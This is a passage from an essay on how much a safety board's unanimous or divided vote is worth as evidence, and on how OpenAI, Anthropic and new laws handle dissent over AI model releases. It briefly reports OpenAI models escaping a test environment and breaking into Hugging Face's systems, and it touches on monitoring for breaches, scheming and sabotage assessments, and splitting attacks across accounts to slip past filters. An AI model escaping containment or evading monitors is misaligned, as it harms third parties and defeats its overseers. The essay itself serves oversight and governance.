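If five members judge independently, the chance that all say "go" is 0.95^5, or 0.774, for a safe system and 0.4^5, or 0.0102, for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is about 76. A decision authority who initially saw a 1 in 10 chance that the system was unsafe would lower that to about 1 in 680 after a unanimous "go".

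The next calculation adds a 20 per cent chance that a common influence, such as an error in a shared briefing, makes everyone say "go" regardless. The members judge independently the other 80 per cent of the time.

- If the system is safe, the chance of five "go" votes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.819.
- If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0102 = 0.208.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.819 / 0.208, or 3.9.

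The same decision authority would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 36. Almost all of the 0.208 comes from the common influence, since five independent reviewers would rarely all miss the flaw. An unsafe system gets a unanimous "go" at least 20 per cent of the time, so unanimity can be at most five times as likely for a safe one, however good the members are. If the chance of a common influence is 10 per cent instead, the ratio for five members is 7.3, and if it is 1 per cent, the ratio is 39.

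These figures assume that the common influence is equally likely whether or not the system is safe, but troubled projects may well put more pressure on their reviewers. If the chance of that influence is 10 per cent for safe systems and 30 per cent for unsafe ones, the ratio drops to 2.6.

### Why a larger board can give weaker evidence

| Members, all saying "go" | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 20% chance of a common influence |
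|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 76 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 5,700 | 3.4 |
| 20 | about 33 million | 2.4 |

The right-hand column rises until the board has five members, then falls, because careful people sometimes object to safe systems. Each independent member has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, so a board of ten has a 40 per cent chance of at least one mistaken "no-go". Ten "go" votes are therefore a little surprising even for a safe system, which makes a common influence a more plausible explanation. The chance of a unanimous "go" for an unsafe system barely changes after five members, because it is already close to its minimum of 20 per cent.

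A divided vote can therefore be better evidence of safety than a unanimous one. In this model the common influence makes everybody say "go", so a single "no-go" shows that the influence was absent. A 9–1 vote in favour is about 200 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, while a 10–0 vote is only 3.4 times as likely. The ratio is still 7 for an 8–2 vote, but it falls to about 0.25 for a 7–3 vote, which is evidence that the system is unsafe.

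A small change in the assumptions greatly reduces the figure of 200. If the common influence leaves each member a 2 per cent chance of saying "no-go" anyway, the ratio for a 9–1 vote drops to about 8, because the lone objector may have escaped an error that the other nine made. That is still about twice the ratio for a 10–0 vote. But an objection from a member who objects to everything, or from an appointed devil's advocate, provides none of this reassurance, because that person would have said "no-go" in any case. The decision authority also needs to read the objection, since one specialist who has found a real crack should outweigh nine colleagues who didn't look for one.

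Adding a member with a separate source of information helps far more than adding several who share the same briefing. If a sixth reviewer gets the same briefing as the first five, another "go" leaves the ratio at 3.9. If the sixth instead works from the raw test data and isn't subject to the common influence, a "go" raises the ratio to 3.9 × 2.4, or about 9.

### When members also hide their doubts

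So far in this second inference, everyone has voted sincerely. If members record only a quarter of their objections, a signature is weaker evidence that the system is safe. A member signs either because she thinks the system is safe or because she does not record her objection. For an unsafe system, the chance that she signs is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.85. For a safe one, it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.99.

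| Recording rate r | Five signatures, no common influence | Five signatures, 20% chance of a common influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Five signatures at r = 0.25 are weaker evidence than one sincere, independent vote, even if the signers share no common influence. If they do share one, the signatures would lower a 1-in-10 estimate of danger only to about 1 in 16. Raising r to 0.9 helps a good deal, but beyond that the common influence is the limit, and better recording adds almost nothing. A board with a low r should therefore work on getting objections into the file, while a board that already records them should look for separate sources of evidence.

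### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet stated in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the conditions. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time in a group of three, 84 per cent in a group of five and about 92 per cent in a group of 11.

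The theorem depends heavily on independence, which real boards seldom have. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, as some FDA panellists apparently did, but it can't remove causes that act on all of them. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared methods and concepts, and even noise or heat in the room. If one member is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

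Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) called the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and proved a theorem with weaker conditions. In their version, shared circumstances can mislead everyone, provided they help more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. If the shared evidence points the wrong way in 10 per cent of cases and the right way in the rest, even a very large board will be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

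Their finding that larger groups do better is consistent with the falling ratios in the table. The theorem is about how often a majority is right across all its votes, whereas the table is only about how much to trust a unanimous "go". A larger board can be worth having because its divided votes are so informative, even though its unanimous ones are less so.

The theorem also assumes that new members are as competent as the old ones. A member who says "go" to everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their vote adds no evidence. Agreement after a discussion is better informed than agreement before it, but less independent, because the members all rely on the same information.

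### Thirteen witnesses

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed a case in which witness after witness picks the same suspect from a police line-up. Using error rates from an experiment, they assumed that a witness picks the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 per cent of the time if he is innocent. They also assumed that 1 per cent of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only man who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks him 90 per cent of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

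Three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt from 50 per cent to a peak of about 94 per cent. Each further witness who agrees lowers it, and with thirteen it is down to 52 per cent. Thirteen witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty man only about once in 5,000 times, but at a biased one they would all pick the suspect about a quarter of the time. Although biased line-ups are rare, this difference is large enough to make bias the main explanation when all thirteen agree.

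The effect appears even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased. The probability of guilt then peaks at five witnesses, and Gunn and colleagues found that it was slightly lower with ten witnesses (about 97.7 per cent) than with three (about 98.3 per cent).

Safety reviewers should agree about a safe system much more often than witnesses agree about a guilty man, so the evidence from a board weakens more slowly as members are added. Gunn and colleagues also treat bias as all or nothing, though they acknowledge that real bias comes in degrees. If biased observations still carry a little information, confidence will fall at first and then rise again as more of them agree. A board of five or ten may be too small for confidence to recover.

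### The Talmudic rule

Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a rule in the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library, Rav Kahana rules that if all the judges in a capital case see fit to convict, they acquit the defendant. A court of 23 judges, called a Sanhedrin, heard ordinary capital cases.

Gunn and colleagues modelled a trial with 23 judges. They assumed that each judge votes to convict 75 per cent of guilty defendants and 14 per cent of innocent ones, but that in a biased trial each votes to convict 95 per cent of the time, regardless of guilt. If the prior chance of guilt is even and the chance of bias is 1 per cent, the probability of guilt is about 59 per cent after a 23–0 vote and above 99.9 per cent after a 17–6 vote. They caution that the exact figures are unlikely to be right. The error rates came from a study of modern juries,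 they chose the 95 per cent arbitrarily, and real judges talk to one another.

The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. A court could not convict on the day it heard the evidence, because overnight a judge might think of a ground for acquittal. If all the judges already favour conviction, nobody is left to look for one. This is closer to the concern a chair would have on noticing that no member has been trying to find a flaw. The passage doesn't claim that a unanimous court is more likely to be wrong about the facts.

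Abraham's *If They All Convicted Him — He Is Acquitted* gives a more statistical explanation: almost every case has some aspect that a judge could view leniently, so at least one of 23 judges should do so, and unanimity suggests bias. A reader replied that the Talmud explicitly ties the rule to the overnight delay. The reader is right about the text, but the statistical argument could still be a sound, separate reason for such a rule.

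Commentators have argued for centuries about what the rule means, and *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes several readings. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century scholar, noted that a judge had to be clever enough to argue that an animal the Bible calls impure was pure. If 23 such judges couldn't produce one argument for the defendant, he suspected collusion. Judah Loew, writing in the sixteenth century, thought a court that did not seriously look for innocence was not acting as a court. Commentators also disagree about whether the rule covered courts of 23 or only the highest court, which had 71 judges.

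The medieval scholar Meir Abulafia reportedly read the passage to mean the opposite. The Aramaic verb usually translated as "acquit" can also mean "send away", and on this reading the court sends the defendant to be executed at once, because his guilt is so clear that the court need not wait overnight. Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara*, adds that surviving editions of Abulafia's commentary do not clearly support the reading later writers credit to him.

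Feldman also reports a compromise based on the wording of Maimonides, the medieval codifier, who described a court that "opened" with a judgement of guilt. On this reading, the rule applies to judges who had all made up their minds before any discussion, and a unanimous guilty verdict reached after a real debate stands. A safety board needs to be careful with this distinction, because agreement before a discussion is more independent, even though nobody has yet tested the reasons for it.

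The rule also gives judges a reason to vote insincerely. A judge who thinks the defendant is guilty and sees that all his colleagues agree could secure a conviction by voting to acquit. According to Feldman, the Ohr HaChaim, a classical commentary, forbids this and requires judges to give their real opinion, though other scholars disagreed. A board that treated unanimity as grounds for rejection would create the same temptation, and a member would soon raise a harmless objection to avoid rejection. Baruch Epstein, a critic of the usual reading, asked why the court didn't add judges or move the case elsewhere. A safety board would do better to take that approach and respond to a suspicious 10–0 vote by bringing in a reviewer with other evidence.

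### When silence and unanimity are informative

Agreement can still be useful evidence. If an organisation has measured r and found it to be 0.98, a blank record reduces a 40 per cent chance of an objection to 1.3 per cent, which would be enough for most readers. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. If 99 per cent of a city's residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare there, assuming they answer truthfully. If only 10 per cent answer, the same zero is much weaker evidence. Likewise, the absence of objections from a board is stronger evidence when every member answered a direct question in writing than when the chair asked "Any objections?" and heard nothing.

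Unanimity is also strong evidence when the hazard would be plain to anyone who looked. Suppose five people inspect a spacecraft window for a large crack. Each says "go" with probability 0.99 if the window is sound and 0.02 if it is cracked, and there is a 1 per cent chance that something, such as a photograph of the wrong window, leads them all to say "go" regardless. Five "go" votes are about 95 times as likely if the window is sound as if it is cracked, so nobody should demand a dissenter before believing them. Abulafia's reported reading of the Talmud rests on the same idea, that some cases are too clear to benefit from further doubt.

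It is hard to know in advance whether a hazard is of this kind. Damaged O-rings and falling foam were plain to see, and NASA still came to accept both. Everyone on a board can share a habit of accepting a visible hazard, and that habit is a common influence even when each member has perfect eyesight. If there were a 20 per cent chance that all five inspectors had learned to accept cracked windows, their unanimous "go" would have a ratio of just under 5.

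## How AI companies and AI law handle dissent over model releases

Outsiders can't measure how many objections go unrecorded inside an AI company, but they can check whether its published release procedure requires anyone to write them down. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both publish such procedures, but neither company's public text requires reviewers to record a colleague's disagreement with a release. Either company may require this internally, and both produce many other written materials, some of which could convey an objection to the people who decide on the release.

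### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Its concern is severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

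OpenAI staff first test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the risk that remains. The group can then ask for more tests or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

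OpenAI's review group gives advice, and the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the decision. That person may approve or reject the group's advice, or decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group and the group's "decision and reasoning". This requires a record of the group's position, which may differ from the positions of its members. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Suppose that four of nine members think a model's safeguards are too weak, and the other five, including the chair, disagree. The file must contain the recommendation to deploy and the reasons for it. It could also include the four objections, but the public framework doesn't require them. Read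 literally, the framework would even let the chair recommend deployment if the other eight members objected.

The CEO or the CEO's designee also appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year and may be reappointed. OpenAI chose this arrangement because it wants both continuity and fresh perspectives. But unlike Harlan Fiske Stone's colleagues on the Supreme Court, who could dissent without worrying about reappointment, a member who wants a second term depends on the executive whose launch the group may question.

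Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is good advice when a better filter would solve the problem, but it could discourage a member who would otherwise recommend waiting six months because nobody understands the test results.

OpenAI employees outside the group can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This lets them object to something they would otherwise not have heard about. Under a separate policy, they can raise concerns about a breach of the framework or about how OpenAI is implementing it. The company promises to track and investigate possible breaches.

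For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying. The framework does not explicitly require the company to disclose that leadership rejected the group's advice or that the group was divided. If the company never publishes such disagreements, a published report without dissent is equally likely whether or not the reviewers agreed. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of dissent is no evidence of agreement. The report may still contain excellent evidence about the model.

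### What the board committee can stop

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, wrote that the Safety and Security Committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. The framework describes a weaker role, in which the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, and the board may reverse them "where necessary".

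If the committee had to approve each release, its members would have an occasion to ask whether anyone objected. A power to reverse a decision helps only if they learn of a reason to use it. NASA's senior managers could have stopped Challenger's launch, but nobody told them about the argument over the seals. A committee that receives only the Safety Advisory Group's final reasoning could likewise be unaware of dissent.

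### Recording the reasons for going ahead

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It covers some disasters too small for the Preparedness Framework, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a deployment.

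When OpenAI finds a model's risks acceptable, it also keeps a useful record of why, and of the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. For example, it might accept a model because users can't get past its filters, and note that this reason would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around them. This resembles the "what would change my mind" line in a good dissent record, except that the people in favour of accepting the risks have to write it.

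An employee who doubted the filters could later compare that condition with what happened. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think the justification has been materially undermined. But the public text doesn't require anyone to record the best case against the release, so a later reader may learn why OpenAI went ahead without learning what anyone said in reply.

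### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was already under way. OpenAI's announcement included no change to who decides on a release or how reviewers record disagreement.

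The same announcement shows how much room staff had for disagreement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might already have reached it. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused, but some training and testing continued under the company's strictest security controls.

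OpenAI could reasonably answer that these controls were the safeguards the framework called for, and that it had found only that Astra might be Critical. An employee could reasonably have argued that all work on Astra should stop until the company published the new standard. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had argued this, so outsiders can't tell whether its leaders overruled an objection, persuaded the objector or never faced one.

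One of OpenAI's new safeguards handles doubt unusually well. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This seems to mean that two teams that think the alarm is false can't outvote a third that thinks it may be real, because the teams would not have conclusively shown it to be false.

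OpenAI's rule covers alarms during training and testing, when a pause is less disruptive. The company has not announced a similar rule for releases, where a reviewer with doubts still has to persuade someone. Robert Lund of Thiokol faced a similar burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch, when he found himself trying to prove that the boosters would fail.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a process with more points at which someone could object. A model now moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees and then to outside customers, and it needs a safety review before each new stage. The company also asks for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

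OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. "May" could mean that a routine move between research systems doesn't need the whole group. But OpenAI's public promise to document decisions and reasoning covers those of the group, so an objection raised in another review may have no guaranteed place in the record.

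OpenAI decided to hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This is good evidence that caution can prevail there. As with NASA's decision to bring Starliner home without its crew, the outcome doesn't show whether anyone had to argue for caution, or how hard.

It is also disputed who now does the work that the Safety Advisory Group relies on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If the company did move the specialists into other teams, their doubts might have to pass through more managers before reaching the group. The specialists might also hear about problems sooner, because they would work beside the people who build the models. The public framework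 doesn't name the team that must compile the reports, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

### Outsiders inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the access was much less than Altman had promised.

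Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

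The blogger thezvi quotes further terms from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

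An OpenAI engineer might tell an assessor that she and three colleagues opposed letting staff use a new model because the tests left out tasks lasting more than a day. Apollo may be able to confirm the gap in testing from the test data and publish it whether or not OpenAI agrees. The engineers' opposition is much harder to confirm without a written record or access to messages, so the public may hear of it only if OpenAI attests to it. The terms protect technical findings fairly well but leave most evidence of dissent under the company's control.

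The engineer may also hesitate to speak. If OpenAI has not approved her in advance, the assessor has to involve the company before they can talk properly, so she can't raise her objection in confidence. If OpenAI has approved her, her colleagues may be able to guess that a criticism came from her.

Slack access might not have helped assessors find dissent, because staff whose messages outsiders can read may become as guarded as the Federal Reserve's officials did. The lack of access is still a serious gap for other purposes, because assessors who can't see what worries employees may not know which questions to ask. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

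ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the main assignments that OpenAI has described. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. None of these assignments is to find out how OpenAI handles disagreement, so all four firms could report that the models behave well without learning whether anybody opposed using them.

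The same article reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested this accusation. If the case reaches discovery, when the parties must hand over documents, California's lawyers may learn more by looking for objections and managers' replies. Like the investigators of Challenger and Columbia, they would be searching only after something had gone wrong.

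### How Anthropic passes criticism to its board

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released, and any model it uses only internally that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Anthropic has to explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why.

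Anthropic's specialists draft a report, and the company then asks its staff for "comprehensive internal feedback", focused on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Both the report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and deployment should go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors.

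This is the closest thing to a dissent record in either company's public rules. If staff persuade the specialists to correct the report, the board can still see both the original criticism and the final version. Someone who saw only the fax Thiokol sent before Challenger's launch would not have seen the engineers' original objections.

However, the policy only requests criticism of the analysis. An employee may think that the report estimates a risk correctly but that Anthropic should not take that risk. The request for feedback doesn't rule out that objection, but it doesn't include it either. The public text also doesn't require anyone to answer each criticism, identify the critic's field, or publish the feedback. It doesn't specify whether the board receives the comments verbatim or in summary.

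The board and the trust normally receive the feedback after the executives have approved the report, so a strong objection could lead them to question the decision but would come too late to inform it. But the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report when a major part of Anthropic's reasoning for going ahead is that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

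Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, and if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy sets out steps for collecting and forwarding staff feedback only for Risk Reports. An employee who opposes a release in the week before it happens may therefore be two months away from the next formal request for criticism. For some models that it has begun to use internally between reports, Anthropic promises to review how it made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable. That review would be a natural place to mention any objections, though the policy does not require it.

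Disagreement is likely because release decisions can depend on subjective judgments. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided not to rely on those assessments alone, and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. A reader would still want to know whether the people who made the assessments all agreed or split, say, six to four.

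### Two hundred readers

Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have ordinary security clearance. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share the complete report with everyone who had that clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share with so many people, especially as the company grew.

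Two hundred readers is still far more than most safety decisions get. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of spotting and reporting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87 per cent. The readers are not fully independent, because they work for the same employer and read the same document. If the specialists left a failed test out of that document, most of the 200 would have no way of knowing.

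Who the 200 readers are also matters, and Anthropic does not explain in the public text how it chooses them. A group that included contractors' liaison staff, junior evaluators and people who had criticised earlier reports would be more likely to find a flaw than 200 managers. The readers also need an easy way to respond. Anthropic expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the risk, which is a narrower task than judging whether the company should have released the model.

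### Asking outsiders to disagree

Anthropic makes a much clearer demand of external reviewers, who must state whether they disagree with any of the Risk Report's key claims and, if so, why. They must also judge whether the company was right to withhold material from the report and whether any of that material bears on their disagreements. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings and lets them criticise the company freely, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. These requirements cover most of the fields a dissent record needs, and reviewers who agree must say so explicitly.

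Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when the report covers a model that it thinks has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that too much is missing. Since 29 April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. A worried employee therefore has to convince only one body outside management to get a second opinion. The trust may ask for a private review, in which case the public might never see the result.

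Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Their incomes and reputations should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These conditions remove two influences that affect every employee, pay from the company and ties to colleagues. But reviewers still rely mainly on Anthropic's account of its tests, so an error in the report could mislead them as easily as it could mislead staff. Reviewers would add more if they could rerun tests themselves.

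Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each part. If one expert reviews biological risks and another reviews sabotage risks, neither has endorsed the whole report, and both might miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. An NRC reviewer's signature has the same limitation when that reviewer checks only one area.

The timing limits what external reviewers can change. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, Anthropic may already have acted on the executives' decision. The company says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust begin theirs, and may later require this. It calls external review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures for it exist.

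### Reporting a broken rule

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of recipients, at least one of whom does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and they can take a complaint about that officer's conduct to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports the company could not substantiate, so managers can't hide a complaint from the board by rejecting it. In March 2026, the company added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

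All this helps an employee who believes that Anthropic has broken its own rules, but it does much less for one who thinks the company followed every rule and still reached a dangerous conclusion. Suppose the specialists estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would help someone build a weapon, and a colleague thinks the figure should be 1 in 50. The specialists have written the report, collected the feedback and obtained both approvals. Unless the colleague can point to a broken commitment, they are disputing the judgment itself, not reporting noncompliance. The Thiokol engineers would have faced the same problem if Diane Vaughan is right that NASA's managers followed their rules.

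Anthropic also pays an outside organisation roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could discover that feedback never reached the board, but has no reason to criticise the company for failing to record individual dissent, because the policy doesn't require that.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal specialists, with feedback from staff |
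| Who decides | CEO or a designee | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Review and reverse decisions | Receives the report and feedback; must approve some reports, as must the trust |
| What the company promises to document or pass on | The group's decision and reasoning, and why the risks are acceptable | The risk assessment and the case for accepting it, with staff feedback for the board and trust |
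| What staff can see | A summary, on request | Full report for at least 200, a lightly redacted one for most others |
| Requirement to record individual dissent | None in the public text | None in the public text |

The table compares promises, and an organisation's practice can be better or worse than its rules. Anthropic's feedback might consist only of minor corrections, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might record every member's doubts without being told to. To find out, an outsider would need to see some of the files or ask the people who took part.

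### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) legally protects some objectors. The version the legislature passed in 2025 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for disclosing a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employees' own managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

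The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are an improvement on channels that only acknowledge reports. The quarterly minimum is slow for a release decision. If an evaluator reports a danger three days before a launch, the directors might not hear of it until weeks after the launch.

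The act's protection for these disclosures covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who happens to notice a problem may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Contractors can't rely on the act's protection because it is written for employees.

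The act is poorly suited to ordinary professional disagreement. An evaluator who has watched a model give working instructions for a nerve agent can describe a specific danger. An evaluator who thinks the company ran too few tests to know whether the model would do so has a weaker claim, because she is arguing that the size of the danger is unknown. Boisjoly made this kind of argument about cold seals, and Michael Peck made it about earthquakes at Diablo Canyon. Most honest disputes about a model's safety are also "debatable among reasonable people", which has already caused trouble for federal whistleblowers.

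The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing how a company treats disagreement. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security promise to encourage a healthy attitude to risk. The code's examples of good signs include staff being able to challenge decisions about serious risks, saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and using internal reporting channels.

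The last example sensibly corrects the habit of treating an unused channel as proof that everyone is content. But these are only examples, and a company could survey its staff about their comfort without learning whether anyone opposed its latest release.

Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. A company could use that explanation to report that two of its seven reviewers had wanted to wait, or it could write only that its chief executive had decided on the advice of an expert group. Neither the code nor the California act requires a company to name, count or answer the reviewers who disagreed.

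## Designing a dissent procedure for an AI release board

An AI company could count and answer the reviewers who oppose a release without a law requiring it. Other fields already use most of the practices it would need, and the example below fits them into three weeks. The company, people and numbers in the example are invented.

Marlow, a small AI developer, wants to sell Finch, a model that can write and run software for hours without supervision. Because Finch could also help people break into computer networks, Marlow's rules allow a release only if filters, separate programs that read each conversation, block such requests. Nine reviewers study the evidence, and the chief executive decides. Marlow plans to launch on the fifteenth working day.

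### Nine private judgements

On day 1, the chair sends the reviewers the test results and one question: "Should Marlow sell Finch version 4.2 to all customers on day 15, with the current filters?" By the end of day 2, each reviewer privately fills in a form with their answer, their estimate of the chance of a serious incident within 90 days, the best reason against release, and what would change their mind. The form defines a serious incident as a break-in that costs its victims more than $1 million.

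Reviewers need a safety case to define its key terms. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument did not define severe harm, so they had to supply a definition. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. If two reviewers fill such gaps differently, they may sign the same approval with different systems in mind.

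Marlow borrows the simultaneous answers from the FDA's advisory committees. The method suits a release board because its members can read most of the evidence at their desks. Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues similarly each read the safety case alone before discussing it, and they recommend this order as a protection against groupthink. Marlow also gives two of its nine reviewers the raw test logs, in case the summary the others read contains a mistake.

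Seven reviewers favour release and two oppose it. Leila Haddad, a test designer, points out that the team tested the filters on an earlier version of Finch. Tomas Vega, a security contractor, thinks an attacker could split a job across several accounts so that no single conversation looks harmful. Two of the seven who favour release also consider Vega's worry the best reason against it, but they find the risk acceptable.

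### The record

The board meets on day 3. Over the next two days the test team repeats its 500 forbidden requests on the final version, and the filters block 481. That answers Haddad's objection, but nobody has time to arrange a proper test of Vega's. On day 5 the board votes again, 8–1 in favour.

| Field | Leila Haddad | Tomas Vega |
|---|---|---|
| Claim disputed | The filters work on the final version | The filters and monitoring will stop a job split across accounts |
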